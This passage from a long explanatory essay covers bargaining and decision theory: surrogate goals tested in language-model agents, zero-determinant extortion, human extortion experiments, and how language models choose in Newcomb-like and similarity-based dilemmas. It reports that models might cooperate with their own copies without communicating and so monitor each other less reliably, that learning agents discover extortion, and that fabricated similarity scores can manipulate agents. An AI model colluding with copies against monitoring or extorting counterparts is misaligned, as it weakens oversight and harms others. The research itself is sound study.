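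| Written by Players 1 and 2 | Payoffs in the original game | What they do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

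Each new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the game keeps the same structure with the stakes cut in half. In both versions, daring is better only if the other player's chance of daring is less than one in six. A player who expected to win still expects 5, and one who expected to lose now expects 3 instead of 1. Both can therefore accept the change without agreeing on who would have won.

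The new game keeps some risk of a crash because both players would have more reason to write "dare" if both could do so safely. The argument also assumes that players treat games with the same structure the same way. This seems reasonable for programs that calculate only with payoffs, but people might be bolder when writing on paper than when driving a car.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own payoff or make contracts with outsiders. In randomly generated games, their methods, especially payments between players, allowed safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. An earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), uses commitments that others can verify afterward.

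Programs can also renegotiate. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe programs that first work out what they would do by default. If that would lead to conflict and both programs are willing to renegotiate, they replace the outcome with one that is better for both. For example, two powers could agree to honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni reports that, under certain conditions, each agent would choose a form of renegotiation that leaves it no worse off than if it had conceded to the other's demand. Two parties who had each demanded $70 out of $100 would then get at least $30 each instead of nothing.

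### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for dealing with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) illustrates the idea with a business dispute. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, and might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent, and he makes the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and is just as likely to work. But if the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

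The surrogate goal doesn't stop Alice from making threats, and Bob's agent gives in as often as before. Alice therefore has no reason to object to it, as she would if Bob committed his agent to refusing every threat. But she does need a reason to switch to the harmless threat of burning money, since both threats work equally well. Bob could make his agent care slightly more about the burned money, or slightly less likely to give in to threats about the advertisements. Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about the money. If she suspects it doesn't, she will make the harmful threat instead.

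Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same. They compared several methods:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the ordinary ones.
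- **Three steps:** They had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and then answer the translation, with a separate prompt for each step. In a variant, they also trained the model to translate.

Fine-tuning and a three-step method worked about equally well, and both were much better than prompting. The separate prompts matter because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in, which would defeat the purpose. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. The tests for these included whether models tried to prevent money from being burned when nobody had made a threat. The fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, which was already old, so the comparison between methods is more informative than any method's absolute performance. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real negotiator could make a counteroffer.

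### Will cheaper conflict lead to bigger demands?

An agent that expects less harm from a failed negotiation may bargain harder, which can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the two parties dividing $100 adopt a rule that gives each of them $30 if they clash and wastes the remaining $40. Demanding $70 is now worth 70(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or 70 − 40*q*, while waiting is still worth 50 − 20*q*. Demanding $70 is therefore better unless the other party is certain to do the same, in which case the two options are equal. If both parties demand $70, each gets $30, compared with an average of $42 without the rule.

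The rule helps if the parties don't change their demands because of it. If each still demands $70 only 40% of the time, they clash 16% of the time. Each then gets $30 from a clash instead of nothing, which raises their average to $46.80. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that agents should join such a scheme only with parties who would have made the same demands if the agent had stayed out. This can be hard to verify because it concerns what someone would have done in a situation that never arose. Surrogate goals may have an advantage here if the other side only needs to confirm that the agent's goals have changed.

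Some researchers want a stronger condition, under which an agent demands only what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the other party wouldn't take part. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that fails this condition because it demands 60% whether or not the other party takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other party wouldn't. It isn't clear whether the condition is necessary.

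The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the example, they could share the $40 instead of wasting it, but each wants most of it, so they could repeat the original dispute over a smaller sum.

Timing is another difficulty, especially for surrogate goals. An agent that sets its demands after adopting the new goal cares about the threats they might provoke, so it has a reason to moderate them. If the demands are set first, whoever sets them knows that any threat will target something they don't care about. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, and an agent in a commitment race may already have made one.

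## What do people and AI systems do in these situations?

An agent may say it would choose one thing but do another when it has something to gain, and neither its answer nor its action may reveal how it decides. Someone who says in a survey that they would take one box might take both when $1,000 is in front of them. A person who does leave the $1,000 behind might be following evidential or functional decision theory, or might suspect a trick. An experiment can show that a decision theory explains a choice only if it uses a case where the theories disagree and rules out other motives, and few experiments do both.

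### Boxes and low offers

Most of the evidence about how people respond to Newcomb's problem is what they say they would do. Gardner's readers and the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey answered a hypothetical question. Neal doubts that anyone will ever run his realistic version of the problem.

He also mentions a possible psychological explanation for one-boxing, which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky discussed in 1992. People who don't know whether the opaque box is full may not think through the two cases separately. They might then take only that box, even though they would take both boxes if they knew it was full or knew it was empty.

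Comparing people's choices with open and closed boxes could not confirm that uncertainty confuses them, because an evidential agent also takes both boxes when it can see inside them and only the opaque box when it can't. A better test would use a coin toss to decide whether to fill the opaque box. An evidential agent would then take both boxes, while someone confused by uncertainty might still take only the opaque one.

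In the ultimatum game, people often reject low offers of real money and leave with nothing. *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness* describes the game as an established way to measure altruistic punishment, in which people give up something to oppose unfairness. A functional responder would also reject a low offer from a proposer who could predict its answer. But a person who rejects $1 out of $10 costs the proposer $9, and if they value the proposer's loss at more than $1, rejecting is the right choice under all three theories. Rejections therefore show that many people care about more than their own winnings, but they don't show which theory those people follow.

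### How to extort someone without threatening them

A player can also extort an opponent over many rounds without stating a demand. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can fix how the two players' gains compare, whatever the other does. They used the standard payoffs, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

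Suppose the extortioner wants her gain above 1 to be three times her opponent's. She needs to remember only the previous round, and she cooperates with a probability that depends on what happened in it:

| Previous round | Her payoff, his payoff | Her gain minus 3 × his gain | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only she cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
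| Only he cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0% |

The last column is the figure in the third column divided by 26, plus 1 if she has just cooperated or 0 if she has just defected. The 26 only determines how strongly she reacts.

This works because her rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Over a long game, the increases and decreases must cancel out, so the average adjustment is zero. Each adjustment is proportional to her gain minus three times his, so that difference must also average zero. Her average gain is therefore three times his. Press and Dyson proved this with matrix algebra and named such strategies "zero-determinant" after a quantity, the determinant, that becomes zero in the proof.

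If the opponent always defects, both players end up with 1 per round. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and she averages 3.73, more than the 3 she would get from constant mutual cooperation. Cooperating is the best he can do, even though she cooperates in only 64% of the rounds. A longer memory doesn't help him, and neither does changing his strategy quickly.

She can't take everything, because as she demands a larger multiple of his gain, his best score falls toward 1 and he has less reason to cooperate. If she sets the multiple to 1, one possible strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies his last move. Other strategies of this kind let her fix his average score anywhere between 1 and 3, but none lets her fix her own.

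Press and Dyson call a player "evolutionary" if he adjusts his play to raise his own score without considering that his opponent might change her play. They simulated such players against an extortioner whose gain was five times theirs. In every run, the evolutionary player made small improvements to his score until he was cooperating fully, at which point she scored 3.94 and he scored 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

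If her opponent thinks she might change her strategy, he can refuse to cooperate until she asks for less. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game. If she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing only costs him money. He is then in a similar position to Armstrong's Countess, who takes the Baron's policy as given.

In this last case, the three decision theories agree that an agent that cares only about its own winnings should cooperate, provided it knows that her strategy is fixed and that nobody chose it by predicting what he would do. His refusal then can't change her strategy, isn't evidence about it and has no other connection to it. The theories might disagree if she had chosen her strategy after predicting whether he would put up with it.

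### Do people give in?

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested the theory on 60 first-year students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers didn't tell the students that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last.

Two of the programs were extortionate. The stronger one took three times the student's gain, like the strategy in the table, but reacted twice as strongly. The other two were "generous". They also rewarded cooperation, but when the players fell short of full cooperation, the program bore most of the loss. All four gave students a financial reason to cooperate in every round. If the students had done so, the extortionate programs would have earned the most, but they earned the least:

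| Program | Students | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. But those students cooperated only 34% of the time, compared with 68% for students facing generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

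A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often against the stronger extortioner lost about €0.011 per round and reduced the program's payoff by €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said afterward that equality had affected their decisions.

The students may not have realized that cooperating would earn them more, since the programs behaved partly at random. But the generous programs were just as complicated, and students learned to cooperate with them. The students may instead have copied whatever their opponent had just done. They cooperated 81% of the time after the opponent cooperated and 22% of the time after it defected. An extortioner defects often, so students who copied it would seem to be punishing it.

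A student might also have refused in the hope that the opponent would relent, which would have been sensible against another person. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, therefore varied what people knew about their opponent and how long they had to learn. They assigned 256 students to eight groups of 32, using the stronger extortionate program and the stronger generous one. The table shows which program earned more:

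| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students don't know the opponent is a computer | Generous | Generous |
| Students know the opponent is a computer | No significant difference | Extortionate |

In the long game where students knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both. Against the extortionate program, their cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.13 points. This was more than it would have earned from constant mutual cooperation, but well below the 3.73 it would have earned against an opponent who always cooperated.

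People can therefore learn to give in to extortion, but they resist much more when the extortioner might be a person. This could be because they want to punish unfair people or because they think a person might back down, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would also give in to a human who followed a fixed strategy.

### Do people extort each other?

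D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) report in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people try to extort one another. But the attempts succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that giving in and continuing to extort were best responses to each other. In other games, cooperation broke down.

Extortion also works better for someone with more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one treatment gave a player in each group an advantage, including the chance to replace a partner. Of the 29 players in this position, 13 became extortioners. They cooperated in 37% of rounds and earned 27.1 cents, while their partners cooperated in 59% and earned 16.1 cents. The other players in this position, who didn't extort, earned 22.1 cents. The players chose whether to extort, so the two groups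 may have differed in other ways.

Punishment doesn't always reform an extortioner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for earning more than their partners. Not counting the bonus, extortionate players earned less than generous players because their partners often defected in response. But the extortioners were no more willing to reward cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. They had little reason to relent when the bonus depended on staying ahead, so their partners' resistance failed, as Press and Dyson's argument implies.

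These results only partly support Frank's claim that anger can protect people from exploitation, because the protection depends on others foreseeing the anger. Hilbe's programs couldn't foresee it, so the angry students lost money. The students' resistance would have made extortion unprofitable for anyone who could choose between the two kinds of program, but later players would have benefited from that, not the students themselves.

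### Learning agents that extort

AI systems face these problems more directly than people do, because anyone with a program's code can copy it, read it or run it to see what it will do. Many AI systems also learn from experience, so they may behave like Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponent, which adapts to whatever strategy it faces.

An agent that knows its opponent is learning can influence what the opponent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two such methods. In the first, LOLA, agents calculate how their actions will change the opponent's next update. Ordinary learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up always defecting, but LOLA agents discovered tit-for-tat without anyone suggesting it. Agents using the second method, M-FOS, discovered zero-determinant extortion on their own.

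Exploiting weaker opponents can also win tournaments. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's contests, people submitted programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) added zero-determinant strategies to the original entries, which changed the original programs' relative ranks only modestly. In a much larger tournament with 272 strategies, the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained automatically, and these seemed to do well partly by exploiting weaker ones. The best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th.

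Researchers at Google studied why extortion between learners can lead to cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used agents that read the history of a 100-round game and predict what will happen next. Such an agent can adapt to its opponent during a game, without any change to its internal settings. Training then changes those settings between games. The experiment had three steps:

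1. They trained an agent against many simple, fixed strategies. It learned to work out which one it was facing and to respond well within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving in a way that led it to cooperate more than was fair.
3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became more cooperative.

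The adaptability that helped the first agent against fixed strategies made it easy to exploit. Training agents against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners, without telling them which was which, also led to cooperation in ten runs with different random seeds. When the researchers identified the opponent to the agents, or left out the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect.

Extortion has a very different result in the commitment races that Kokotajlo describes, where two agents can bind themselves to incompatible demands. The Google agents had not bound themselves, so each could still respond to the other. Mutual extortion might be worse between agents that could bind themselves to a demand.

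None of these agents needs an unusual decision theory, because what an agent does in one round affects what its opponent does later. A causal agent with enough foresight would therefore extort an adaptive opponent too. The payoffs and training explain the behavior, and nobody programmed either side to reason about predictors or logical dependence.

### A learning agent in front of the two boxes

Ordinary learning methods can do badly when a reward depends on a prediction of the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that, in problems like Newcomb's, agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on ratifiable policies. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, so these agents can't settle on it, even though one-boxers earn more.

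Aryal and colleagues tested a different kind of agent, based on a theory called infra-Bayesianism. When this agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it chooses the policy with the best worst case. For example, if one slot machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and another between 40% and 80%, and the agent knows nothing more, it always plays the second.

In this version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability of taking only the opaque box, and the predictor bases its forecast on that probability. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. The agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the threshold Neal gives for when the opaque box's prize is ten times the clear box's.

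This shows that the program calculates correctly, but not that an agent could learn to take one box. The researchers gave the program all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. Since the problem was fully specified, worst-case reasoning doesn't seem to explain the result either. The result depends on the agent comparing whole policies and knowing that the predictor reads its policy. An updateless causal agent would make the same choice. The result therefore counts only against versions of causal decision theory that choose each act separately, though Aryal and colleagues count it against the theory as a whole.

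### What language models say they would choose

Many copies of the same language model may work at once, and developers may use one copy to monitor another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives this as a reason to test how models reason about decisions. Models that favor EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating. That could help them work together, but it could also make a model less reliable at monitoring its copies.

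The tests use a dataset that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Some questions measure capability by asking what a particular theory recommends, and others measure attitude by asking what the model itself would do where CDT and EDT disagree. Among the models of that time, those that did better on the capability questions agreed with EDT more often. Anthropic found the same pattern in its 2026 models. It also found that the models understood the theories better, and agreed with EDT more, when they used more computation to answer.

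More capable models may favor EDT because they reason better and recognize it as the better theory. Or they may just be better at reproducing the views of the writers they learned from, since the human writing they were trained on includes arguments about these problems. The correlation between capability and favoring EDT is consistent with both explanations.

The scores also can't show that a model favors EDT over functional decision theory (FDT), because the dataset measures agreement only with CDT and EDT. Emery Cooper, who worked on the dataset, examined 17 attitude questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 hadn't fully agreed with the EDT answer. On 13 of them, EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all recommended the same thing. On only two did ordinary EDT recommend something different from the other two theories. A model that followed FDT could therefore get a high EDT score.

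Some questions do not measure whether a model accepts CDT. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example in which an assistant notices that a program will train an AI agent to act more as CDT recommends, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone could easily say "no" without accepting CDT.

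The smoking lesion separates FDT from a simple version of EDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that leading models from early 2026 would take one box in Newcomb's problem and would smoke in the smoking lesion. FDT recommends both choices, though an evidential agent that accepts the tickle defense could also smoke. But both problems are famous, so the models may have been repeating common answers. Cooper found that Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking when a question presented the smoking lesion's structure in a new form. FDT and EDT with the tickle defense both recommend smoking there, so the model was not applying either theory consistently.

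Training might also push models toward CDT. Anthropic cites an argument by Alex Mallen that many training methods reinforce the actions that cause a model to get high rewards. Suppose copies of a model play the twin prisoner's dilemma against each other, and training reinforces whichever answers score above average. Against the same mixture of opponents, a copy that defects always gets $1,000 more than one that cooperates. Training therefore favors defection, even though the copies would all get more money if they all cooperated than if they all defected. How much this matters depends on how often training involves games like this and whether the habit of defecting carries over to other decisions.

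### What they do when the other player is similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, asked nine language models to choose in a prisoner's dilemma played once. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. The payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, so the models gained nothing by choosing well, unlike the Google agents, whose training depended on their scores.

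Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The scores affected them in different ways:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten answers at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%.
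- GPT-4o chose both options often at every level, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

The models that cooperated often wrote something resembling evidential reasoning. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Then the expected payoff is 2 × the similarity score for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when the score is above 50%. A few models assumed instead that a player who didn't match them would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%.

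GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player as a separate agent that it couldn't influence. All the models considered their own payoff in their reasoning but mostly showed no concern for the other player's welfare, so kindness is an unlikely explanation for the cooperation. But a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced its answer, and another language model did the large-scale classification of that reasoning.

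Other results are hard to reconcile with any decision theory. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities. Claude Haiku's cooperation no longer dropped sharply at high scores when the prompt named a test as the supposed source of the score.

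The clearest check was to tell the models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Agreement between two random sequences doesn't help predict how another player will choose, so an evidential or functional agent should ignore it. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that such scores were meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to the random scores much as they did to the others. Kundu and colleagues compare this to research showing that people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

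The researchers then gave the models real scores. In one method, they measured how often two models gave the same answers on a test. In the other, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were. The table shows the average payoff, on a scale where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2:

| Source of the similarity score | Researchers measured agreement | Models judged each other |
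|---|---|---|
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Very difficult exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models' answers to the difficult exam questions often differed, so their measured similarity scores were low and they nearly always defected. When the models instead judged each other on the same questions, they rated themselves as much more alike and cooperated more.

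An opponent can exploit a model that cooperates whenever it sees a high score by inventing one and then defecting, which gives the opponent 3 and the model nothing. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated scores to manipulate AI agents, and advise against relying on scores that nobody can verify. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score, so this trick wouldn't work on it, but it would also miss out on mutual cooperation with an exact copy of itself.
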